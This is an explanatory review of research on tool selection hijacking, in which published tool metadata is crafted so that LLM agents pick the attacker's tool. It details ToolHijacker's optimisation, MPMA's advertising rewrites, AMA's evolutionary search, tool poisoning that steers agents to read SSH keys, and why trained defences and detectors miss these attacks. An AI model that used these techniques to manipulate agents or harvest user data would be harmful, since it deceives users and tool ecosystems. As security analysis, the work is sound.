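# Tool selection hijacking: how attackers get LLM agents to choose their tools

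## How an agent chooses a tool, and what a tool's publisher controls

A large language model (LLM) produces text, so it needs outside programs, called tools, to look up a forecast, send an email or query a database. An LLM agent is a system in which a model calls tools on its own to carry out a user's request. Many agents use tools that third parties publish, and when several tools do the same job, the agent has to pick one. It picks mostly by reading each tool's metadata, which the publisher writes: the tool's name, its description and the list of inputs it accepts. Tool selection hijacking means writing that metadata so that agents choose the publisher's tool over its rivals, regardless of merit. In 2025, three research groups published such attacks: ToolHijacker, the MCP preference manipulation attack (MPMA) and the attractive metadata attack (AMA).

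### Retrieval, then selection

An agent with a large tool library (all the tools it could use) typically chooses a tool in two steps. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ToolHijacker, describes them formally. First, a program called the retriever narrows the library to a few candidates. It converts the request q into a list of numbers, f_q(q), and the text of each tool d into another list, f_d(d), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then computes a similarity score for each tool, Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d)), for example the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and keeps the k tools with the highest scores, the top-k. Then a language model, the selector, receives a single prompt containing the request and the names and descriptions of those k tools, and answers with the name of one.

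In an invented example, a user asks whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow. The library holds five tools, and k is 3.

| Tool (all invented) | Original score | After SkyInfo adds praise | After SkyInfo adds weather terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CityForecast | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| WeatherNow | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RainRadar | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SkyInfo | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CurrencyConverter | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

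With the original descriptions, the retriever passes on CityForecast, WeatherNow and RainRadar, and the selector names CityForecast, whose description mentions daily forecasts by city. SkyInfo's publisher wants the traffic and adds several sentences praising the tool. The praise has little to do with rain in Lisbon, so SkyInfo's score drops to 0.58 and it doesn't reach the selector. The publisher then tries text about rain, cities and tomorrow's weather. SkyInfo's score rises to 0.79 and it replaces RainRadar on the shortlist, but the selector still names CityForecast from the three plausible entries. An attacker's tool is one whose metadata someone has written to win selection, whether or not its code also does harm. It has to get through both steps, and wording that helps at one can hurt at the other.

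Many real agents skip retrieval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets agents discover and call outside tools. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes its parts: a host, which is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor; clients, which manage the host's connections; and servers, programs that each offer one or more tools. When a server connects, it registers its tools with the client. Simple hosts then show the model every tool definition at the start of each conversation. According to the protocol's *client best practices*, this is fine for a handful of tools, but hosts should switch to searching once the definitions fill roughly 1% to 5% of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent switches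 at roughly 30 tools on the models that support it, according to GitHub's *tool search* documentation.

When a user has only three or four servers, an attacker just has to get the selector to choose their tool, but with hundreds of tools, the attacker's tool must also get through a search step. GitHub advises publishers to write descriptions with the words people would search for, which is sound advice for an honest developer but is also how SkyInfo got onto the shortlist.

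### What the publisher writes and what winning is worth

In the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool definition has a name, an input schema, an optional description and some other optional fields. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without the user naming them. Anyone can publish a server. Tool descriptions are free text, and Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not validate them.

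*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, divides a tool into four parts: name, description, input schema and implementation. The model sees the first three but cannot inspect the code, so before the first call it has no direct way of knowing whether the tool is accurate, fast, or does what its description says. The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. These measures offer some protection against data leaks, but they are less help to a user who doesn't know which of two weather tools to trust.

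An attacker can benefit in several ways when an agent selects their tool. The agent sends inputs to the tool it calls, so the tool receives whatever the request contained, and perhaps more. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that extracted private details about the user from the agent while barely disrupting the user's own task. Other attackers may only want money. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a publisher who charges for use or earns from advertising, and whose tool need not do anything else wrong. The selected tool also supplies the answer, so its publisher can supply a false one.

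### Identical tools, edited descriptions

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording of a tool's description matters by itself. They took cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which each case pairs a user's request with the one tool needed to meet it. They added a copy of the tool to each case, with the same function and inputs, a name that differed only by a final digit, and an edited description. Then they counted how often the model called each version correctly.

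A tool's position in the list strongly affected whether a model used it. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first-listed tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.7% and 0%. To keep position from distorting the comparison, the researchers ran every case in both orders, which gave 516 test cases for each edit. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited version to correct uses of the original for each edit.

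| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertion that the tool is the best and deserves priority (strongest wording) | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Famous company or person as maker or endorser | 1.09 to 1.44 | at most 1.06 |
| User numbers or popularity figures | 1.11 to 1.29 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Longer text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
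| Professional or casual tone | 1.11 or 1.09 | 0.98 or 0.95 |
| Added translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Six of the edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

With the combined edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. It used at least one of the two correctly in 80.6% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical. The edits changed which tool the model used but had little effect on how often it used one correctly, so a user would have had little reason to notice.

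Faghih and colleagues then compared the edits with one another on ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and several small models tuned for calling tools. Every edit beat the original description on average, though the margins varied widely. Assertive wording worked on all ten models. It was most effective on o4-mini, OpenAI's reasoning model, which used the assertive version in 87.2% of cases and never used the original. ToolACE-2-8B used the assertive version in 65.1% of cases and the original in 18.9%. Claims that a tool was maintained influenced the OpenAI models more than the rest, while usage examples had more influence on most of the open models. Combining edits did not always help. With the combined description, o4-mini used the edited tool in 45.4% of cases and the original in 37.8%, a much smaller gap than with assertive wording alone. The researchers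 wonder whether reasoning amplifies these biases, but they tested only one reasoning model, too few to tell.

The design isolates the cause very well but is less realistic. When the two tools are copies, neither suits the request better, so wording should have its greatest effect. The design doesn't show whether the same sentences would beat a tool that suits the request better. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, offer some evidence on this from newer models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus). They varied one field at a time among tools that could all do the job. When a request asked for a copy to a second recipient and only one email tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was second in the list. This suggests that fit can override position,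 but they did not test fit against assertive wording.

In their other results, the list of inputs had the largest and most consistent effect on selection. Renaming an email tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10% against an otherwise identical rival, probably because the new name suggests an account number rather than an address. Descriptions that explained the inputs or the results tended to raise selection in these 2026 models too. Tool names seldom mattered, and when only the names differed, the models often chose whichever tool was listed first.

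Agents also favour some tools over others when nobody is trying to influence them. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools. Averaging bias towards particular tools with bias towards list positions, it found that 25% to 38% of choices would have had to change to make selection even. The strongest predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the tool's metadata matched the request in meaning. An attack's success rate, the share of test requests for which the agent chooses the attacker's tool, therefore means little without the baseline rate, which is how often the agent chose that tool before anyone changed its metadata.

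### Where documentation ends and attack begins

An honest publisher can also win a lot of traffic by writing a better description. In their study of 10,831 servers, Wang and colleagues found many poor descriptions, including 3,449 cases that gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 that did not describe what the tool returns. They then took ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and rewrote one description in each group to be accurate, complete, concise and clear about when to use the tool. Across 1,000 requests, gpt-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time. Group averages ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems, and the model chose the rewritten server most often when requests were vague.

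The study compares that 72% with 20%, the share each would get from an even split among five. The 20% was not measured on the same servers before the rewrite, and the *BiasBusters* results suggest that an even split is a poor guess for any one tool, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. Still, the advantage appeared in all ten groups, and it came from descriptions that the researchers had corrected to match the code.

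A high selection rate therefore doesn't prove manipulation. It seems more useful to ask whether each sentence in a description is true of the code and helps match the tool to a request. An explanation of what each input means meets both criteria. Readers can't check a boast that a tool is the best available, and a plea for priority doesn't describe the tool at all. Claims about maintenance or user numbers are harder to judge, since they are true of some tools but easy to fake. Even the good-practice standard comes close to inviting promotion, because Wang and colleagues want a description to state when an agent should prefer the tool over others.

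A reviewer with the source code can check whether a tool's description is true, but an agent choosing a tool cannot. Faghih and colleagues therefore doubt that training models to ignore puffery would be enough. They propose giving agents a record, gathered from other agents, of how each tool has behaved in past use.

### Tool poisoning and the quarrel over "prompt injection"

Tool poisoning is a different attack that uses the same text field. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an attack in which a malicious description changes how the agent uses other, legitimate tools. In the paper's example, a user asks for a new directory, and an instruction planted in an unrelated tool's description leads the agent to read the user's private SSH keys with an ordinary file reader. The planted instruction can also make the agent call the right tool with altered arguments, so that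 an email goes to the wrong person. The poisoned tool never has to run. In selection hijacking, the attacker gains only when the agent calls the attacker's tool, so that tool will appear in a log of tool calls. Shen and colleagues put biased selection and poisoned descriptions into one broad category because both call for checks on the metadata.

Researchers also disagree about whether selection hijacking is prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Shi and colleagues use the term in their paper's title. Wang and colleagues, who devised MPMA, call it "a specialized form of prompt injection" because manipulative content enters the model's input through a tool's name and description. Mo and colleagues say that AMA works "without requiring prompt injection" because its metadata is valid, ordinary-looking text that does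 not change the agent's instructions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as injection. If the term covers any text planted to steer a model, all three attacks qualify. A narrower definition requires the text to function as a command, which includes an order to choose a certain tool but excludes a flattering product description, even though both appear in the same field and can produce the same call. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing a defence, because a filter that looks for planted commands would miss a flattering description.

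## ToolHijacker: one tool document that wins both retrieval and selection

SkyInfo's invented publisher never found wording that got through both retrieval and selection. ToolHijacker, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues posted in April 2025 and presented at the NDSS computer security conference in 2026, addresses both with a single description. One part of the text is written for the retriever and the other for the selector.

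### What the attacker can and cannot see

The attacker picks a task, such as answering questions about the weather, and publishes one tool for it on an open platform. The attacker wants agents to choose that tool however users word their requests. The attacker knows the task and the platform's format for tool metadata (the paper's "tool document"), but cannot read the other tools in the library, see users' requests, or find out which retriever, selector or value of k the agent uses. The attacker also cannot send the agent test requests to see which tool it picks. Shi and colleagues call this a "no-box" setting, which is stricter than the usual black-box setting, where an attacker can query the target.

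The attacker builds a replica of the agent with a shadow retriever, a shadow model and stand-in tools, some relevant to the task and some not. A language model writes a few stand-in requests for the task. The main experiments used five, none of which appeared in the tests. Shi and colleagues expect wording that gets a tool chosen in the replica to work on the real agent too, because different retrievers learn similar patterns of meaning and different language models train on overlapping data.

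The attacker then looks for the metadata d that maximises this score:

(1/m) Σᵢ 1[ E(qᵢ, Top-k(qᵢ; D ∪ {d})) = the attacker's tool ]

The formula describes only the replica, where q₁ to qₘ are the stand-in requests, D is the set of stand-in tools, and E is the shadow model. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the shadow model chooses the attacker's tool and 0 when it doesn't. The score is therefore the share of stand-in requests for which the shadow model chooses the attacker's tool. If it does so for four of five requests, the score is 0.8.

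The researchers wrote the tool's name by hand and optimised only the description. They left the list of inputs alone because earlier work had suggested that models choose mainly by name and description. In the 2026 experiments on newer models, the list of inputs had the largest effect, so an attacker today may also be able to influence selection through that list.

### Writing R and S

The score is hard to maximise directly because it changes only in steps of one whole request. Most small edits leave it unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. Shi and colleagues therefore split the description into two pieces, R followed by S, and worked on each separately. R describes the task so that the retriever shortlists the tool, and S gets the selector to choose it. They built a gradient-free version of the attack, in which the attacker only needs to send prompts to language models,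 and a gradient-based version, which requires the weights of the shadow models. With those weights, the attacker can calculate how changing each token (a word or a fragment of one) would affect the result.

R is the easier piece. In the gradient-free version, a language model writes a general description of a tool that could meet all the stand-in requests. This works because a description of what a tool does and a request for that service are close in meaning. The gradient-based version starts from that text and swaps tokens to raise the average similarity between the description and the requests:

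(1/m) Σᵢ Sim(f(qᵢ), f(R ⊕ S))

Here f is the shadow retriever's conversion of text into numbers, and ⊕ joins the two pieces end to end.

For S, the gradient-free version repeats four steps:

1. A language model working for the attacker writes several variants of the current S.
2. The shadow model receives each stand-in request along with the attacker's tool and four rivals, and names one tool.
3. Each variant scores one point for every request it wins.
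4. If a variant wins every request, the search ends. Otherwise the best variants survive, and the attacker's model sees their scores and the shadow model's answers before it writes the next batch.

This search takes about 18 model queries on average. In a test on one task with two variants per round, it took one round of 12 queries, two to write the variants and ten to score them. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, criticises the search for getting stuck on wordings that small changes can't improve. This problem is unlikely to have had much effect on searches this short, but it may matter against harder targets.

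The gradient-based version replaces the count of wins with something smoother, the probability that the shadow model will name the attacker's tool. It adjusts the tokens of S to reduce a total loss with three terms:

L = L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃

- L₁, the alignment loss, is −log P(the full answer naming the tool). It falls as the shadow model becomes more likely to give the whole answer the attacker wants, including its formatting.
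- L₂, the consistency loss, is −log P(the tool's name). It puts extra weight on the part of the answer that decides which tool the agent calls.
- L₃, the perplexity loss, is −(1/n) Σⱼ log P(Tⱼ | the text before it), where T₁ to Tₙ are the tokens of S. It measures how unexpected the text is on average, so reducing it keeps S readable.

The constants α and β weight the second and third terms. During the search, the researchers moved the attacker's tool to different places in the list, a sensible precaution since position strongly affects selection. They also introduced the stand-in requests gradually to keep the search stable. Writing S this way took about eight hours on one NVIDIA A800 graphics processor.

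Dropping L₁ cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o (2024) from 95% to 54%, dropping L₂ cut it to 56%, and dropping L₃ cut it to 5%. Shi and colleagues think GPT-4o treated the resulting unnatural text as suspicious. The garbled text was tuned on Llama-3-8B, so it may instead have been meaningless to GPT-4o. The test covered only one task and can't separate these explanations, but either way the attacker has a reason to write readable text even when nobody is screening for gibberish.

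### Results on eight models

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on two tool libraries. MetaTool has 199 tools from OpenAI's former plugin store. ToolBench has 9,650 from the marketplace RapidAPI, after the researchers removed duplicates and tools with empty descriptions. They chose ten tasks for each library and prepared 100 requests per task. The retriever, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, passed five tools to the selector. Before the attack, the models chose a suitable tool for 90.5% to 99.6% of requests. The table shows how often the models chose the attacker's tool once it was in the library.

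| Selector (year) | MetaTool, gradient-free | MetaTool, gradient-based | ToolBench, gradient-free | ToolBench, gradient-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 98.2% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 91.0% | 92.8% | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 94.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3-70B (2024) | 97.0% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 99.6% | 99.4% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
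| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 85.4% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 74.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 92.1% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 96.7% | 92.2% | 88.2% | 83.9% |

Claude 3 Haiku resisted best in three of the four columns, and GPT-3.5 did in the other. Two of the models had an unfair disadvantage. Llama-3.3-70B was also the shadow model for the gradient-free attack, and Llama-3-8B was the shadow model for the gradient-based one, so in those cases the attacker had rehearsed on the target itself. The other results show that the wording carries over to models the attacker never used. (The paper's April 2025 version gave slightly different figures, including 96.43% for the gradient-free attack on GPT-4o with MetaTool.)

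On ToolBench, the gradient-free tool reached the shortlist for 96.1% of requests, although it was one entry among thousands. GPT-4o chose it for 88.2% of requests, so most of its failures came at the selection step.

On GPT-4o, the best of seven earlier attacks was PoisonedRAG, which was designed to plant false text in documents that a model consults. It succeeded on 39.3% of requests on MetaTool and 58.3% on ToolBench. JudgeDeceiver, an earlier attack by several of the ToolHijacker researchers on models that grade answers, succeeded on 30.2% and 26.4%. None of the five handwritten attacks exceeded 28.2% on either library.

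These competing attacks were at a disadvantage, though. PoisonedRAG tunes its text to a single request, and the handwritten attacks were commands with no description of the task, so the retriever was unlikely to shortlist them. A fairer comparison would use a good task description followed by a handwritten command, but the paper reports no such test. Since the gradient-free search often finished within a round or two, a competent human writer might have done nearly as well.

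### Why the attack needs both parts

The researchers also tried each part alone on GPT-4o, using a MetaTool task about finding images of space.

| Description | Gradient-free: shortlisted | Gradient-free: chosen | Gradient-based: shortlisted | Gradient-based: chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R and S | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| R only | 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| S only | 65% | 63% | 99% | 16% |

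In the gradient-free version, R alone always got the tool shortlisted, but GPT-4o almost always chose a genuine tool instead. With S alone, the tool missed the shortlist for about a third of requests, but GPT-4o chose it nearly every time it was shortlisted. The gradient-based S picked up enough of the task's vocabulary to get the tool shortlisted without R, but the tool was then selected for only 16% of requests, perhaps because the search had tuned S to work alongside R.

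The 5% for R alone also serves as a rough baseline for the attacker's tool. The tool is new, so it has no earlier selection rate, and the main experiments didn't test an honestly described version of it. R alone is close to an honest description, and its 5% is below the 20% that an even split among five tools would give. On this task, at least, S accounts for nearly all of the attack's success.

Most of the tests of what the attacker needs to guess correctly used the same task. The gradient-free attack depended little on good guesses. It won at least 92% of requests even when the attacker had only one stand-in request, and its average across the eight target models stayed between 94.75% and 99.5% whichever of the eight served as the shadow model. The gradient-based attack was more sensitive. It won 32% with one stand-in request, and 34% on Llama-3-70B with Llama-2-7B as the shadow model.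 The attacker's guess about the length of the shortlist also mattered. With only two tools in the replica's shortlist, success fell as the real shortlist grew, but with five it stayed high on real shortlists of up to ten.

The researchers also tried the tool on 900 requests from the other nine MetaTool tasks. The gradient-free tool was selected for none of them, and the gradient-based tool for one. This makes the attack harder to notice, since users with other tasks see nothing odd. It happened mostly because the retriever shortlisted the gradient-free tool for only two of the 900 requests (0.22%). An agent that skips retrieval and shows the model every tool would put S in front of the selector on every request, which the paper doesn't test. The gradient-based result is slightly reassuring, because that tool was shortlisted for 36 of the unrelated requests (4%) and still selected only once.

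### Defences that train the selector

In all of these tests, the selector's prompt already had one simple protection: instructions both before and after the tool descriptions, so that the model read its real task last. Shi and colleagues then tried two stronger defences that retrain the model.

StruQ separates the input into a trusted instruction and untrusted data, and trains the model to ignore commands in the data. SecAlign trains the model on examples of prompt injection, each paired with a safe and an unsafe response, so it learns to prefer the safe one. The table shows the attack success rate against models trained with each method.

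| Defence | MetaTool, gradient-free | MetaTool, gradient-based | ToolBench, gradient-free | ToolBench, gradient-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ | 99.6% | 97.9% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| SecAlign | 97.5% | 92.1% | 86.9% | 84.6% |

SecAlign helped a little more than StruQ, but under attack neither model chose a correct tool for more than 11.3% of requests. Both defences train a model not to let outside text divert it from the user's task. But here the task is to choose a tool, so the model has to let the tool descriptions influence it, and naming the attacker's tool is a valid answer.

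### Defences that screen the metadata

The other defences try to spot the attacker's tool before its description reaches the selector. Known-answer detection puts an instruction in front of the suspect text, telling a model to repeat a certain phrase and ignore what follows. If the phrase is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead, and the detector flags it. DataSentinel, which the researchers added after the first version of the paper, works the same way but uses a model trained to be easy to divert, which makes hidden commands easier to detect.

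Perplexity detection flags text that is too improbable under a language model. Shi and colleagues set the threshold using 100 clean descriptions, aiming to flag no more than about 1% of benign tools. Windowed perplexity checks short stretches of text, five tokens at a time for MetaTool and ten for ToolBench, because averaging over a whole description can hide a few words of gibberish.

Each test included only ten attacker tools per library. The table shows how many of those ten each detector caught and what share of benign tools it wrongly flagged.

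| Detector | MetaTool, gradient-free | MetaTool, gradient-based | ToolBench, gradient-free | ToolBench, gradient-based | Honest tools flagged (MetaTool, ToolBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known-answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0%, 0.01% |
| DataSentinel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0%, 2.61% |
| Perplexity | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.01%, 0.85% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0%, 2.99% |

No detector caught any of the ten gradient-free tools. Ten is a small sample, though, and a detector that catches one in five would still miss all ten about 11% of the time. False alarms were also a problem on ToolBench, where windowed perplexity caught two gradient-based tools but flagged nearly 300 benign ones.

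People also did poorly at detecting the malicious tools. Six participants labeled tools as malicious or benign in sets of 200, 400 and 600 ToolBench tools, each containing seven of the attacker's. In most of the tests, they missed six of the seven malicious tools (85.71%). (The paper's introduction gives the same percentage for windowed perplexity, but that figure comes from the earlier version and doesn't match the final results above.) With 600 tools, they flagged benign tools at a slightly higher rate than malicious ones, so they did no better than guessing.

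### Does the text contain instructions?

Shi and colleagues say StruQ and SecAlign fail because the attack's tool descriptions "lack jarring or obvious instructions". Their own material makes this hard to accept. In their conference slides, the example of a finished S tells the agent to prefer the attacker's tool for every query. In the paper, they instruct the attacker's language model to use firm wording of this kind, and they start the search for S from a plain command. *Spoofing the Toolbox* also describes S as text that explicitly encourages the agent to choose the tool.

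The slide may be a simplified example, and the participants' poor results suggest that untrained readers don't notice the finished descriptions. The claim is also true in a limited sense, because the text stays on the subject of tools and doesn't tell the model to abandon its task. That seems to explain the known-answer result better. An instruction to prefer a certain tool doesn't conflict with an instruction to repeat a phrase, so the detector doesn't flag it.

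If S usually contains such an order, ToolHijacker is prompt injection even under the narrow definition. A much simpler check might then catch it by searching each description for sentences that tell the agent which tool to choose. Some tool directories already ban such wording. The paper doesn't test this kind of filter, so its results don't show how many of the tools would have passed, or how easily an attacker could rephrase S to get around it.

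If every tool on the shortlist belonged to the attacker, even a selector that ignored every such instruction could only choose one of the attacker's tools. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) fill the top-k shortlist by publishing many tools whose metadata together covers a wide range of requests, which crowds out the genuine tools. On ToolBench, the attack succeeded for up to 95% of requests when the attacker's tools made up about 1% of the library.

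## MPMA and the attractive metadata attack: descriptions that persuade

ToolHijacker uses part of its text to get past the retriever. When an agent has no retriever, an attacker can use the whole text to influence which tool the agent chooses. MPMA and AMA both work this way. The MPMA attacker wants paid calls, and the AMA attacker wants the user's private data.

### MPMA: a plain boast and a quieter one

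Wang and colleagues posted MPMA in May 2025 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. In MPMA, the attacker publishes a paid MCP server on an open directory, and users install it alongside competing servers. The attacker controls the tool's name and description but not the model.

The direct version of the attack involves no optimisation. The attacker prefixes the honest description with a sentence claiming that the tool is the best in the world, or puts the word "best" in front of the tool's name.

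Users and directory reviewers can read that text too, so the researchers also built a less obvious version. GPT-4o rewrites the honest description in one of four advertising styles: authoritative (posing as expert advice), emotional, exaggerated or subliminal (hinting at benefits). A genetic algorithm, a search that makes new candidates by altering and combining old ones, then makes the text less conspicuous:

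1. The attacker fills a pool with copies of the advertisement.
2. A language model tones down the obvious exaggeration in each text while keeping its advertising character. It also merges each text with another from the pool.
3. GPT-4o reads the old and new texts together and keeps the ten that it finds most appealing without being overtly exaggerated.
4. After five rounds of steps 2 and 3, GPT-4o picks the winner.

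This search relies on GPT-4o's judgment of advertising and never checks whether a model would choose the tool. ToolHijacker's search, by contrast, scored each variant by the requests for which the tool was chosen.

The researchers tested both versions on eight kinds of server, including weather, time, web search and cryptocurrency prices. The attacker's server competed with five others that did the same job, shared one name and had paraphrased descriptions. Five models handled ten requests per server in Cline, a coding assistant that connects to MCP servers. When the boast was in the description, the models chose the attacker's server for 100% of requests in almost every combination of model and server. Putting the boast in the name also reached 100% in most combinations but did poorly in a few of the GPT-4o tests. The table shows the attack success rates for the advertising version, averaged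 over the eight servers.

| Model (year) | Authoritative | Emotional | Exaggerated | Subliminal | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 100% | 95.00% | 83.75% | 88.75% | 91.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 96.25% | 63.75% | 65.00% | 90.00% | 78.75% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 95.00% | 38.75% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 73.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 95.00% | 53.75% | 28.75% | 73.75% | 62.81% |
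| GPT-4o (2024) | 22.50% | 17.50% | 13.75% | 35.00% | 22.19% |

The authoritative style did best on four of the five models, but extra detail may have mattered more than the authoritative tone. In the paper's example for the time server, the finished authoritative description no longer mentions experts, and it is 38 words long, compared with six for the original and nine for the finished exaggerated version.

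Toning down the advertisements raised their average success rate from 50.94% to 62.81% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 64.69% to 73.75% on Qwen3 and from 9.06% to 22.19% on GPT-4o. The rate changed by less than one point on the other two models.

Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o has some defence of its own against manipulation. That is hard to reconcile with the success of the direct version, since such a defence should block the most obvious boasts first.

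### The missing baseline

Wang and colleagues compare all these figures with a baseline of 16.67%, which they did not measure. They reason that the six servers are equivalent, so each has a one-in-six chance of being chosen. But a tool's place in the list can greatly affect how often it is chosen, as Faghih and colleagues found with identical tools. The MPMA paper doesn't report where the attacker's server was listed, so its true baseline could have been close to zero or well above half.

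The paper's results also cast doubt on the 16.67%. Before the genetic algorithm toned down the emotional and subliminal advertisements, GPT-4o chose them for none of 160 requests, when an even split would have given about 27. Either the florid wording made GPT-4o less likely to choose the tool, or GPT-4o would rarely have chosen it anyway. Running the same requests with the honest description in place of the attacker's would have shown which.

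Wording clearly mattered in some cases. On the web search server, DeepSeek-V3 always chose the authoritative and subliminal versions and never chose the emotional and exaggerated ones, which a fixed preference for one position can't explain. Position alone also can't easily explain the rates near 100% across many servers. Without a measured baseline, though, GPT-4o's 22.19% could be a gain or a loss.

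For seven of the eight servers, the ten requests also amount to fewer than ten independent tests, because they were one sentence with a detail changed, such as the city in a question about the time. This may be why more than half of the 160 combinations of model, server and style came out at exactly 0% or 100%. Wang and colleagues say testing was slow because they had not automated it.

### Judging whether a description looks suspicious

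To test whether the manipulation was detectable, the researchers asked five models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5) whether each description seemed malicious or misleading. With eight servers, each type of description received 40 verdicts. The models flagged the direct boast in 37.5% of verdicts and the original, honest descriptions in 10%. They flagged the finished advertisements less often than the originals: 5% for emotional, 2.5% for exaggerated, and none for authoritative or subliminal.

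The honest descriptions and the advertisements differed by two to four verdicts out of 40, too few to show that advertising looks safer than plain text. The test also favoured the attacker. The judges first received three labelled examples, one plain description marked as harmless and two gushing ones marked as suspicious. These primed them to flag gushing language, which the genetic algorithm had removed from the advertisements. GPT-4o was also one of the judges, although it had helped to write and select the advertisements.

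Three human annotators also rated the descriptions. They found the toned-down advertisements less suspicious than the first drafts, and every advertising style less suspicious than the direct boast.

A judge that checks for malice may be right to pass a mildly promotional description of a clock tool. A stricter test would check whether each sentence is true and useful.

### When most of the sellers cheat

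If boasting works, rivals will copy it, so Wang and colleagues tested eight time servers together: two with direct boasts, four with advertisements and two honest ones. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an honest server for every request. Qwen3 always chose the server with the boast in its description, and GPT-4o always chose the one with the exaggerated advertisement.

The three models that chose an honest server generated explanations favoring the most straightforward tool. The researchers call this "over-manipulation" and suggest that so much promotion made the models wary. A plain description may also stand out when most of the others are advertisements, or the honest servers may have been well placed in the list. GPT-4o's choice calls for caution, because in the main experiment it never picked the exaggerated time server over five honest rivals. The test used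 only one kind of server and one repeated question, so it can't show whether competition would make the attack unprofitable.

### The $248,000 estimate

Wang and colleagues estimate that the direct attack could bring in about $248,000 a year from web search servers alone. They start with Brave Search, which had 17,000 deployments on one directory, and multiply by ten to cover other platforms of similar size. They assume that 1% of users pay, each paying user makes ten calls a day, and 1,000 calls cost $5.

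Those assumptions give 1,700 paying users, 17,000 calls and $85 a day, or $31,025 a year. The paper reports $310,250, ten times too much. It also omits Perplexity's $19,345 from its total for what it calls the top five search servers. Correcting both errors, and accepting the paper's figures for the other servers, lowers the total from $413,983 to $154,103. The paper assigns 60% of the total to the attacker, so its estimate of the attacker's revenue drops from about $248,000 to about $92,000.

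Even the corrected figure depends on guesses about how many people pay and how many servers each installs. It also seems to assume that 80% of users have installed the attacker's server, which may be the hardest part of the scheme.

### AMA: breeding the metadata that models choose

AMA, which Mo and colleagues posted in August 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year, tests its metadata as it goes. It also rewrites the tool's list of inputs, along with the name and description. The attacker can use that list to request private details, which the agent then fills in when it calls the tool. The attacker can publish tools and study public tool collections but, according to Mo and colleagues, cannot alter the agent's design, training data or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

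The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads some sample requests, the ordinary tools and the current candidates, and writes a batch of new candidates from each current one. Each new candidate keeps a record of its parent.
2. A test measures how often a model chooses each new candidate.
3. Each candidate receives a score based on that rate and on its improvement over its parent.
4. The candidates with the highest scores go into the next round.

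The score for a candidate is:

V = p + λ(p − p_parent)

Here p is the share of requests for which the model chose the candidate, p_parent is the same share for its parent, and λ sets how much improvement counts. Suppose λ is 0.5. Candidate A wins 70% of requests and its parent won 60%, so A scores 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.75. Candidate B wins 65% and its parent won 40%, so B scores 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.775 and ranks higher. The scoring favours B because the change that produced it was a large improvement, and another like it might produce a candidate that beats A. With λ at zero, the search would keep the candidates with the highest p.

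### How much the attacker has to know

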